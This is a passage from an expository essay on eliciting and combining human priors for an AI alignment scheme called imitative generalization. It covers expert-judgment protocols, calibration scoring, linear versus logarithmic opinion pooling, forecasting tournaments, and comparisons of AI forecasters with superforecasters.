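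All nine experts had strong credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The analysts gave weight to only two of them. Their pooled answers scored 0.93, while a pool that weighted all nine equally scored 0.044. This comparison is biased toward the weighted pool because the analysts chose the weights using the same 13 questions used to score the pools. The weighting also affected the conclusions less than the scores. The two pools had similar median damage estimates, though the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

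The median loss in the weighted pool was about $138 million a year. Sport fishing accounted for $106 million of this, with a 5% chance that its losses exceeded $800 million. The experts' ranges for wildlife watching were so wide that the researchers dropped it from the total. Pairwise comparisons would have hidden that uncertainty, because an even split between two claims looks the same whether labellers have good grounds for it or no idea.

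The Great Lakes study's answers about lakes without invasive species can't be checked. Trusting them means assuming that people who judged the real 2006 well would also judge an imaginary 2006 well. Scoring labellers on claims with known answers would require the same extrapolation, from claims that can be checked to claims that can't. The extrapolation was small in the Great Lakes study because the calibration questions and the targets concerned the same fish, anglers and units.

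### How good the experts are

Few specialists do well on Cooke's score. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05. If all the experts had been calibrated and the questions independent, about 304 would have scored above 0.05. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. The experts were answering questions from their own fields, for clients who meant to use the answers. About two thirds of the studies had at least two experts above 0.05, but about a fifth had none.

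Reputation is a poor guide to who estimates well. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people estimate events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and coral bleaching. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy. The most accurate and best calibrated people weren't among those other participants had recommended. The one clear difference was between women and men. In the first round, women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, partly because women's ranges were wider.

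Past performance is a better guide. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested whether differences between experts were just luck, using 49 studies with 530 experts. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel and scored the resulting imaginary experts. If the differences were luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but in the real panels the best experts did better and the scores were more spread out, with significance levels between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². An expert's performance therefore carries over from one question to the next within a study, though some of this may just be a stable habit of giving wide or narrow ranges.

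Skill at estimating doesn't seem to carry over from general knowledge to specialist fields. Colson and Cooke warn against testing experts with almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict how they will do in their own fields. Developers who scored labellers on quiz questions would learn little about whose view of a technical background model to trust.

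Giving more weight to the experts who score best on calibration questions usually improves the pooled judgment. Nobody can check the answers to the target questions, so researchers test this by setting aside some calibration questions, computing weights from the rest, and scoring the pool on the ones they set aside. In 2008, Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, computed weights from 80% of the questions and found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 more recent studies. With the same method, Cooke and colleagues found that they did better in 42 of 49. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, performance weights would do better in 42 or more of 49 studies about twice in ten million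 tries.

The advantage of performance weighting comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the questions set aside, the performance-weighted pools had an average accuracy score of 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weights, but they were about twice as informative, which roughly corresponds to ranges half as wide. Halving a range raises the log prior of a value inside it by 0.7 nats, which is useful, but ordinary overprecision can lower it by 2.5 nats per quantity. Cooke and colleagues found the largest advantage where one expert received all the weight, so the gain does not come from listening to more people.

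In an elicitation study about the Great Barrier Reef, adding people beyond a small group also did little to improve accuracy. Groups of five to nine participants were usually more accurate than their typical member, but pooling all 58 people who finished the study did no better than the average small group. This is consistent with many participants making the same errors.

### Too few questions, and related ones

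Most of these studies used about ten calibration questions. According to Williams and colleagues, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe estimate that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference in calibration of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments. One person answering 20 questions a day would need about 77 working days to make that many.

Cooke's defenders can reply that real differences are often much larger than 0.1. Thirteen questions were enough to separate the best Great Lakes expert from the worst. But besides discarding the worst experts, the method divides weight among the best, whose scores are close, and a single question can matter a great deal to that division.

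The study by Williams and colleagues shows how much an expert's weight can depend on the choice of calibration questions. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions, six about percentages and four about numbers of people per 100,000. One specialist did badly on the four and got no weight, while the other two got 0.52 and 0.48. With only the percentage questions, the same specialist would have had the highest weight, at 0.45. When the group discussed the four questions, this specialist's views moved closer to the others'. The unit of measurement had apparently caused at least part of the trouble, but whether an expert is struggling with the unit or doesn't know the disease can't be told from the score.

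Calibration questions also tend to be related. If five of the ten concern fish catches in different lakes and the year was unusually warm, an expert may get all five wrong for that one reason, but the score treats them as five separate failures. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, showed in simulations that the standard method can give up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05, when only 5% should score that low. In three real studies on political violence, conflict, and oil and growth, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

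The simplest of Calleo's proposed corrections replaces the number of questions with the equivalent number of independent questions. The expert with five misses in ten scored 0.014. If those ten questions were equivalent to only six independent ones, T would fall from 10.6 to 6.4 and the score would rise to about 0.09. Some of the 233 or so experts who scored 0.05 or less may therefore be better than their scores suggest, though dependence is unlikely to explain scores below 0.0001. Analysts still have to decide how the questions are related, and Calleo found that this choice affects how individual experts are judged.

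Adding more questions on the same subject helps only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions. A developer who tested labellers on a thousand claims about dogs might learn how well each of them judges claims about dogs, but not much about their calibration in general.

### Comparisons between the protocols

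Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare these protocols properly. The closest is the study by Williams and colleagues, in which the three specialists answered the ten calibration questions alone and later again in a SHELF meeting. The logarithmic score measures how much probability a person or pool gave to the true answers, and a lower score is better.

| Source of the answers | Logarithmic score | Squared error of the medians |
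|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Equal weights | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Classical model | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| SHELF | 34.9 | 18.8 |

All three methods of combining the experts' judgments beat the best single expert on the logarithmic score. SHELF did best on that measure, while the classical model had the most accurate medians. The differences between the methods are small: SHELF beat the classical model by 1.4 nats, apparently over all ten questions together. With only three experts, these differences could easily be due to chance. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts had already thought about every question once.

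The reef study also let people revise their answers, but it had far more participants. It compared their answers before and after discussion. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate. The small groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. When the groups' best estimates changed, they improved only about half the time.

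The choice of protocol therefore seems to matter less than having one, and many organizations have none. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to the British agency that decides which treatments the health service should pay for. All but two used expert opinion, for a total of 173 numbers, but only four of the agency's appraisals included specific details of how it was obtained.

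### What a judgment costs

In their guide to IDEA, Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for no more than 15 to 20 quantities in a day of face-to-face work, or one every 24 to 32 minutes over eight hours. They take two weeks to four months to prepare, depending on how well the client has defined the questions, and a single group then needs two to six weeks to answer up to 20 or 30 of them. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that a formal study can easily take months or years. Total prices are harder to find. The guide says that remote work suits a "modest budget", and PBL says that the choice depends on the price one is willing to pay, but neither gives a figure.

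The reef study shows how long each stage of an elicitation can take. The researchers invited 305 people in February 2016, and 101 agreed to take part. After a teleconference on 1 March, participants had two weeks to answer 21 questions. They received feedback on 18 March, exchanged comments for ten days, and sent their final answers by 4 April. By then 58 people were left, or 19% of those invited. The last outcomes needed to check the answers arrived in October, and one question could never be checked because the agency counting stranded turtles had changed its methods.

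At 20 quantities a day, each of the nine experts in the Great Lakes study would need 2.7 days to answer the 54 questions, or about 24 expert-days in total. That produces 41 pooled estimates, or 1.7 per expert-day. The table applies this rate to larger numbers, assuming 220 working days a year and excluding analysts' and facilitators' time.

| What counts as a judgment | Yield per expert-day | Time for 10,000 | Time for 1,000,000 |
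|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's answer to any question | 20 | 2.3 years | 230 years |
| One expert's answer to a target question | 15 | 3 years | 300 years |
| A pooled answer from nine experts | 1.7 | 27 years | 2,700 years |

These are person-years of work, so more experts can shorten the wait. If an expert-day cost $1,000, which is only a guess, 10,000 pooled answers would cost about $6 million and a million would cost about $590 million. A large AI company could easily afford the first and perhaps the second. Getting a million answers in a year would take 2,700 full-time specialists, and finding them would probably be harder than paying them, especially if only one in five of those invited stays to the end.

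A study for the World Health Organization suggests that collecting 10,000 judgments is feasible if the questions are similar enough. In *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026) asked experts how much of the illness from each of 40 hazards, such as parasites and heavy metals, came from food, water, soil and other routes, and from which foods. They repeated the questions for 17 regions, each a group of countries. With six routes and 14 food groups, the full grid has 13,600 cells. The researchers saved effort by reusing 41 calibration questions across the grid, 13 for each combination of hazard and region, and by training experts with short videos and exercises lasting at most 45 minutes. Experts chose the hazards and regions they knew. Even so, almost three years passed between the public call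 for experts in July 2023 and publication in 2026.

The researchers also supplied the study's smallest probabilities themselves. Where a route made no biological sense, they pre-filled the questionnaire with a median of one in a million and a range from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, which experts could change if they disagreed. This was a practical decision, and the exact values hardly matter for estimating the burden of disease, though they would greatly affect a log prior because the two ends of that range are 9.2 nats apart.

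When a search keeps changing Z, waiting time is a bigger obstacle than total effort. If each panel takes at least two weeks, 500 consecutive rounds would take at least 19 years.

### From fish catches to background models

Some parts of Z would suit these protocols well. A background model for forecasting contains guesses at important quantities, such as a disease's reproduction number, for which a panel of epidemiologists could give a careful distribution. But the developers would have to treat the tails of that distribution differently. In the classical model, the analyst extends the range of the experts' answers by 10% at each end and gives everything outside it a probability of zero. Assigning zero does little harm in a study of fish catches, but in Z it would create a prior that D could never correct.

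Any tails in SHELF's curves come largely from the facilitator's choice of curve. Suppose an expert gives a median of 10 and an upper quartile of 14. A normal curve and a log-normal curve can both match these numbers. If the true value is 40, its log prior is 7.7 nats higher under the log-normal curve than under the normal curve. Nothing the expert has said shows which curve is right, and the expert probably couldn't tell us.

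The protocols are less useful for rules and general claims, which make up much of Z. Colson and Cooke relay a test of when expert judgment is appropriate. The ideal subject is one that could be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The behaviour of a god is at the other extreme, because no relevant measurements exist. The claim that a breed's name shouldn't depend on the weather falls in between. People have good reasons to believe it, but it isn't a quantity, so nobody can give a 90% range for it.

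Calibration questions for such claims would be hard to write. Hanea and colleagues advise analysts to use exactly the same format as the target questions and to choose questions that require the same kind of thinking, because they see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another. Developers would therefore need general rules whose settled verdicts the labellers didn't already know. But rules with settled verdicts are often famous, and the lesser-known ones may be obscure because they are unlike the rules that matter.

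Developers could get around this by turning a rule into a count. For example, they could ask how many of 200 recognized dog breeds have names that refer to weather or terrain, instead of asking how plausible the snow guidebook is. Anyone can look up the answer, so the question can be used for calibration, and a low count is evidence against the guidebook. But someone still has to decide which count is relevant to which rule, and how closely the rule's plausibility should follow the count. That decision is also a judgment of plausibility, and there is no calibration question for it.

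Performance weights also raise O'Hagan's question of whose belief the result represents. The Great Lakes estimates came from two of nine people. That is reasonable for an agency that wants the right answer, but developers who want to record faithfully what people in general believe should not exclude most of them. SHELF's impartial observer, who has heard all the evidence and every argument about it, is closer to the careful thinker Christiano had in mind. A group of experts using SHELF needs a good part of an hour to describe that observer's view of a single number.

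Panels are too slow to supply the ratings that train an imitation model, but they could check some of them. At the Great Lakes rate, 200 pooled judgments would take about 120 expert-days. Developers could use some of the judgments on a random sample of the claims in the final Z, to see whether the training ratings are biased in one direction, and the rest on the few claims that most affect the answers on D*. The random sample would have to consist mainly of quantities and counts, because those are the claims on which anyone can tell whether the panel's own judgments are good.

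## Forecasting tournaments and the rules for combining beliefs

Expert panels usually use a formula to combine their members' probabilities, and any version of imitative generalization with more than one labeller would need one too. The choice of formula can change a log prior by several nats, and every formula has some unwelcome property. Forecasting tournaments, which have scored more than a million probabilities from members of the public, show how accurate pooled beliefs are, at least for questions about the next few months or years.

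### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Suppose one labeller gives a guidebook a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The linear pool is their average, 0.455. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiates, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no claim, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The labellers' odds are 9 and 1/99, so the pooled odds are about 0.30, which is a probability of about 0.23.

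| Second labeller's probability | Linear pool with 0.9 | Logarithmic pool with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.23 |
| 0.0001 | 0.450 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0 |

When the second labeller's probability falls by a factor of a hundred, the linear pool barely moves, while the logarithmic pool falls by a factor of about eight. If the second labeller gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the first labeller believes. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore apply logarithmic pooling only to people who give every possibility some chance. Otherwise every possibility might get a zero from someone, and the pooled values could not be rescaled to sum to one.

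Labellers who write 0% often mean "very unlikely", so developers would have to replace the zeros with some small number. If one labeller in ten writes 0%, replacing it with one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the pooled log prior by about 0.7 nats. But logarithmic pooling suits the search because the rescaling adds the same constant to every candidate's score, so developers could just average the labellers' log priors.

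### Properties that no rule combines

Suppose two people consider two claims independent. One gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1, so they put the chance that both claims are true at 0.81 and 0.01. The linear pool averages their probabilities, which gives 0.5 for each claim and 0.41 for both together. Independent claims would have a joint probability of 0.25, so averaging makes the claims dependent even though both people consider them independent. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 here, but it can create similar dependence when there are more possibilities to consider.

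Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, report that the only linear or logarithmic rules that always preserve independence are dictatorships, in which one person has all the weight. They consider this a practical problem, because a group whose rule fails to preserve independence can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Dietrich and List are less worried, because people may judge two claims independent by accident. They see a case for preserving only the judgments of independence that reflect what causes what. The figure of 0.41 can even be defended, because if you don't know which of the two people to trust, learning that one claim is true is a reason to trust the optimist about the other.

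The result can also depend on whether developers pool beliefs before or after updating on evidence. Suppose one labeller gives the wolf guidebook a probability of 0.9 and the snow guidebook 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The photograph of a husky on grass then favours the wolf guidebook by a factor of 19. If developers take the linear pool first and update it on the photograph, the wolf guidebook ends at 0.95. If each labeller updates first, the average is 0.84. The logarithmic pool gives 0.95 in either order, a property called external Bayesianity. Imitative generalization pools first and then updates on D, so with linear pooling it would not reproduce the average of the beliefs people would hold after each updating on D.

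Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this counts heavily against linear pooling. They cite Howard Raiffa, who showed in 1968 that the two orders give the same result if the weights shift towards whoever gave the new evidence a higher probability. In the example, the weights would have to move from 50:50 to 86:14. That seems reasonable, since the labeller who favoured the wolf guidebook also gave the photograph a higher probability.

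The best-known impossibility result concerns three requirements for a pooling rule. The rule should keep any set of beliefs that everyone shares, set the pooled probability of a claim using only people's probabilities for that claim, and have external Bayesianity. If there are more than two possibilities, only linear pooling meets the first two requirements, and it meets the third only when it is a dictatorship. The table compares the two rules with a third option, keeping everyone's priors without combining them.

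| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Keeping every prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a whole set of beliefs that everyone shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a probability that everyone gives to one claim | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses only people's probabilities for the claim in question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the same result if people update before or after pooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never makes independent claims dependent | No | No | Yes |

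The logarithmic pool fails on single claims because the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. The pooled chance of no rain is 50% if the options are rain and no rain, but about 51% if rain is split into heavy and light.

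The difference is much larger for long texts. For example, one labeller might give each of a guidebook's 100 independent claims a probability of 0.99, while another gives each claim 0.9.

| How developers pool | Chance that all 100 claims are true |
|---|---|
| Linear, judging the guidebook as a whole | 18% |
| Linear, claim by claim | 0.35% |
| Logarithmic, judging the guidebook as a whole | 0.39% |
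| Logarithmic, claim by claim | 3.7% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by about 4 nats, although the labellers' beliefs are the same in every row. In the top row, the doubter has almost no influence. If the doubter gave each claim 0.5 instead of 0.9, the answer would still be 18%. A search using this rule would favour guidebooks with a few firm believers, because others' doubts could lower a score only slightly.

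### Separate evidence

Sometimes the right combined probability lies outside the range of the individual opinions. *Opinion Pooling* discusses a doctor who is 97% sure that a drug dose is correct and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. The colleague's agreement should raise the doctor's confidence above 97%, but averaging the two figures would lower it.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two experts want to know whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, so both experts start at a probability of 1/2. Each then sees a practice flip land heads and moves to 2/3. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 2/3, which is correct if the experts saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the correct answer is 3/4.

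The usual remedy is extremizing, which pushes a pooled probability towards 0 or 1 by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2, for example, 70% becomes 84%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a justification that doesn't depend on forecasters having separate evidence. Someone who believes 99% can report a number that is far too low but only slightly too high, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally that if people's forecasts differ, no body of information would justify their weighted average.

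In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules for combining forecasts, using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool was more accurate than the linear pool, and extremizing the logarithmic pool helped further, with the best powers between about 1.2 and 3.9. But *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that teams of the best forecasters needed little or no extremizing, apparently because they had already shared what they knew. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), if forecasters share enough information, the right correction can even be to move the combined forecast towards the middle.

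Extremizing would therefore be risky for priors. Most people's conviction that a breed's name shouldn't depend on the weather comes from much the same experience of animals and words. Suppose a thousand labellers all find the wolf guidebook 10,000 times as plausible as the snow guidebook. The logarithmic pool puts the wolf guidebook ahead by 9.2 nats. Multiplying the labellers' probabilities together, as Dietrich and List recommend when people's information is entirely private, would put it ahead by about 9,200 nats, even though the labellers don't have a thousand separate bodies of evidence. If the labellers were mistaken, four photographs as informative as the husky on grass, but favouring the snow guidebook, would overturn the first lead. Overturning the second would take more than 3,100 such photographs.

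Extremizing usually pushes probabilities away from 50%, but *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that a pooling rule should account for the probability people would have given before they had any evidence. Suppose a guidebook starts with a one in a million chance, and two people with separate evidence each raise it to 1%. Combining their evidence gives 99%, whereas extremizing away from 50% by squaring the odds gives 0.01%.

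### Averaging ranges

Cooke and colleagues describe averaging the limits of experts' ranges as a common and severe mistake. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a quantity is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the lower limits and then the upper limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution with half its weight near each expert's range, which at least shows that the experts disagree.

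The mistake can also make a best guess less accurate. The answer to the calibration question about *Salmonella* in ground beef was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Over 570 such questions, errors were about 1.5 times as large when medians were averaged as when the median was taken from an equally weighted pool. Averaged ranges do even worse on calibration, failing a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 expert panels and at the 0.1% level in nine, according to Colson and Cooke.

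The same mistake would be easy to make in a background model for epidemics. If half the labellers think a disease spreads slowly and half think it spreads fast, a Z that contains the average rate would misrepresent all of their views.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament with questions about world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters and submitted pooled probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, who could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed. In their book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner count more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions.

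The project's researchers also randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Training took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years. The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, according to Tetlock and Gardner.

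Each year the researchers also moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group from one year to the next, so most had not merely been lucky. It is harder to say how much of their later success came from selection, because they also gained capable teammates and a prestigious title.

Finally, the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and extremized the result. With all these measures, it beat the simple average of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, puts the superforecasters' advantage over the other research teams at 35% to 72%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that the scoring rule didn't always reward honest probabilities, so some of that advantage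 may have come from exploiting it. But even if this added 10% to 20%, the project would still have won.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) see these results as an answer to philosophers who doubted that anyone can give a meaningful probability to a unique event. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of the forecasts into a few broad categories, like the verbal ones that intelligence analysts use, and found that accuracy consistently fell. Differences of a few percentage points therefore carried information, even though O'Hagan's imaginary taxi drivers seemed unable to tell 95% from near certainty.

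The forecasts were cheap. In a 2015 study of the project's first two years, Mellers and colleagues counted more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, or about 200 each. If a forecaster receives $250 a year, each forecast costs about $2.50, excluding the cost of running the project. The specialists in the earlier estimate, at $1,000 a day for 20 answers, would cost $50 an answer. But the forecasts concerned only 199 events, an average of about 750 per event, and many were revisions of earlier answers, which take less effort than judging something new. The project shows that developers could afford a great many judgments, at least when the judgments cover only about 200 claims.

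### The tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to make forecasts about risks that nobody will be able to score for decades. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and discussed these risks in four stages over four months. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people more accurate.

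The discussions did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced a report in which the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6% and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, a difference of about 2 nats. This eightfold difference remained after months of argument among informed people, with a reward for persuading others. A scheme may therefore fail if it relies on careful reflection to lead everyone to the same prior.

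By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

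Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Across four AI questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while experts assigned 24.6%. One of these outcomes was an AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not generally underestimate change.

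The institute then checked whether the most accurate people on these questions took a particular view of the long-run risks, but the correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy gave no guidance on whose view to believe. With such small differences in accuracy and only 38 questions, the test would have missed a modest link. Still, it is the closest anyone has come to testing a plan that many versions of the scheme rely on, which is to score people on claims with known answers and give the best scorers more weight on the rest.

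### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

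Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, with little updating. The company also suspects that AI systems are copying market prices. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

A comparison with current human forecasts gives a similar result, though. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as a team of the ten best AI bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. The bot team trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual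 bot, compared with nine in the spring.

Bigger teams of bots did worse. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points because the weaker bots' forecasts diluted the better ones. Weak forecasters can also make a human crowd less accurate, so a scheme with thousands of labellers would probably have to select or weight them.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) attributes the bots' success mainly to thoroughness. In half an hour, a bot can do research that would take a human forecaster a week. He now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than he once thought, since people often use it in place of analysis they have no time for. If so, forecasting accuracy is a poor measure of what imitative generalization needs from people. A bot that checks every base rate may forecast as well as a superforecaster without sharing the superforecaster's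 sense of which explanations are plausible.

### From forecasts to priors

The tournaments show that many ordinary people, with an hour's training and regular feedback, can give useful probabilities about unfamiliar subjects at low cost, and that pooling the probabilities of a moderate number of them is usually better than relying on a typical one. These results are the best evidence for the scheme so far, but three features of tournaments limit what we can conclude from them.

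Every tournament question resolves, usually within a year or so. Forecasters find out how they did, and organisers use the results to choose weights and an extremizing power. Nobody could fit these parameters for a collection of background models that will never resolve. Resolution also doesn't help much with very small probabilities, which scoring rules barely distinguish. To check whether "one in ten thousand" is right, organisers would need tens of thousands of questions given that probability, and the Good Judgment Project had about 500 questions in total.

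Tournament organisers also write short questions, a sentence or two with a definite deadline, and discard those that nobody could settle. A search over guidebooks instead produces long texts and moves towards those that people are most likely to overrate. Forecasters in open tournaments can skip subjects they know nothing about, but someone has to rate whatever the search produces.

Finally, forecasters do research, and Mellers and colleagues found that those who updated their beliefs often were more accurate. But a forecast made after a week's reading is no longer a prior in the sense the scheme needs. If a labeller studies photographs of huskies before rating the wolf guidebook, and D contains similar photographs, the search counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the labeller has already seen a photograph of a husky on grass and moved 2.9 nats towards the wolf guidebook. If that photograph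 is also in D, the search adds another 2.9 nats. Developers would have to let labellers learn about the world in general while keeping them away from whatever D contains, which is difficult if D is a large part of the internet.

### Whose prior to use

When people disagree, a linear pool of their priors is a prior that none of them holds, and by Satopää and Ungar's result no single person could arrive at it by learning something that the group's members know. Dietrich and List think that linear pooling can be justified only as a fair way of representing everyone, and that logarithmic or multiplicative pooling is better if the aim is to reflect the evidence. Developers would have to choose between these aims, because a fair compromise between labellers may be a poor guide to D*, and the most accurate pool may give most labellers little say.

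Developers who train one network on all the labellers' comparisons combine the labellers' beliefs without choosing a rule for doing so. Suppose 60% of labellers find guidebook A 1.1 times as plausible as B, 40% find B a million times as plausible as A, and everyone picks the guidebook they find more plausible. The network learns to put A ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.4 nats, whereas linear pooling puts B ahead by 0.8 nats and logarithmic pooling puts B ahead by 5.5 nats. The usual training method thus amounts to a vote, in which a slight preference counts as much as a firm conviction. It may be wise to stop a minority with strong views from winning, but developers should at least do so deliberately.

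The case for pooling is mainly practical. Pooling removes random errors and prevents any one person's peculiarities from deciding the result, and it greatly improved accuracy in the existential risk tournament. It also spreads the work, since one person rating 200 guidebooks a day would produce only 44,000 ratings in a working year of 220 days.

Using one person's prior would avoid the impossibility results, since a dictatorship has every property in the table. It would also clarify the question of what a human would conclude from D, because there would be a particular human to ask. Elkin and Pettigrew accept a dictator when one member of a group has all the evidence the others have, such as the head of an intelligence agency who sees every report. But nobody has everyone else's evidence on everything a background model covers. The prior would also include the chosen person's errors, and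 someone would have to justify choosing that person over everyone else.

Keeping several priors separate lets developers see whether disagreement between them changes the answers. They could run the search once with each prior and compare the answers on D*. Suppose three groups of labellers put the wolf guidebook ahead of the snow guidebook by 9 nats, ahead by 5 nats and behind by 2.3 nats. With only huskies on snow in D, the third group's search picks the snow guidebook. After one photograph of a husky on grass, all three searches pick the wolf guidebook, and nobody has to decide whose prior was right. If the answers still differ, developers know the answer depends on the prior and they should look for more data or leave the question to people.

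This option takes a lot of work, since each prior needs its own ratings and its own search, and it provides no way to resolve disagreements between the searches. Elkin and Pettigrew also note that an expert who knows the group will keep every opinion can submit an extreme one and stretch the group's range to something like 1% to 99%. They see no settled way to give such experts less weight without abandoning the equal treatment that makes the option attractive.

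Developers could limit the work by keeping only a few priors, one for each large group that still disagrees with the others after discussion, and pooling beliefs within each group. The existential risk tournament ended with two such groups, whose median probabilities of extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.38%. Pooling these medians logarithmically would give about 1.1% and hide the disagreement. Running the search once with each median would show whether the disagreement affects the result.

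## Experiments that infer priors from people's choices

Cognitive scientists have developed ways to infer people's priors without asking them to state probabilities, which forecasters and expert panels have to do. People guess a quantity, learn a rule or choose between two pictures, and the researchers work out which prior would explain the answers. These methods might suit labellers who can't tell a probability of 98% from one of 99%, but the results depend on assumptions about how people's beliefs lead to their choices.

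### Guessing a total from a part

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, gave 350 undergraduates a partial figure and asked them to predict the total. For example, if a film has earned $40 million so far, how much will it earn altogether? Other questions were about life spans, poems, pharaohs' reigns and time spent on hold. Each student answered one question on each of five subjects.

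The best guess depends on the prior. Let t be the figure so far and T the total. If someone is equally likely to come across the film at any point in its takings, each value of t up to T has probability 1/T, and Bayes' rule gives

P(T | t) ∝ P(T) × 1/T, for T no smaller than t

A sensible guess is the median of this distribution. Each shape of prior leads to a different rule for guessing.

| Shape of the prior | Example | Best guess |
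|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Life spans | Near the average, until t approaches it; then slightly more than t |
| Power law (many small values, a few huge ones) | Film takings | t multiplied by a constant |
| Erlang distribution (a hump with a long tail) | Pharaohs' reigns | t plus a constant |

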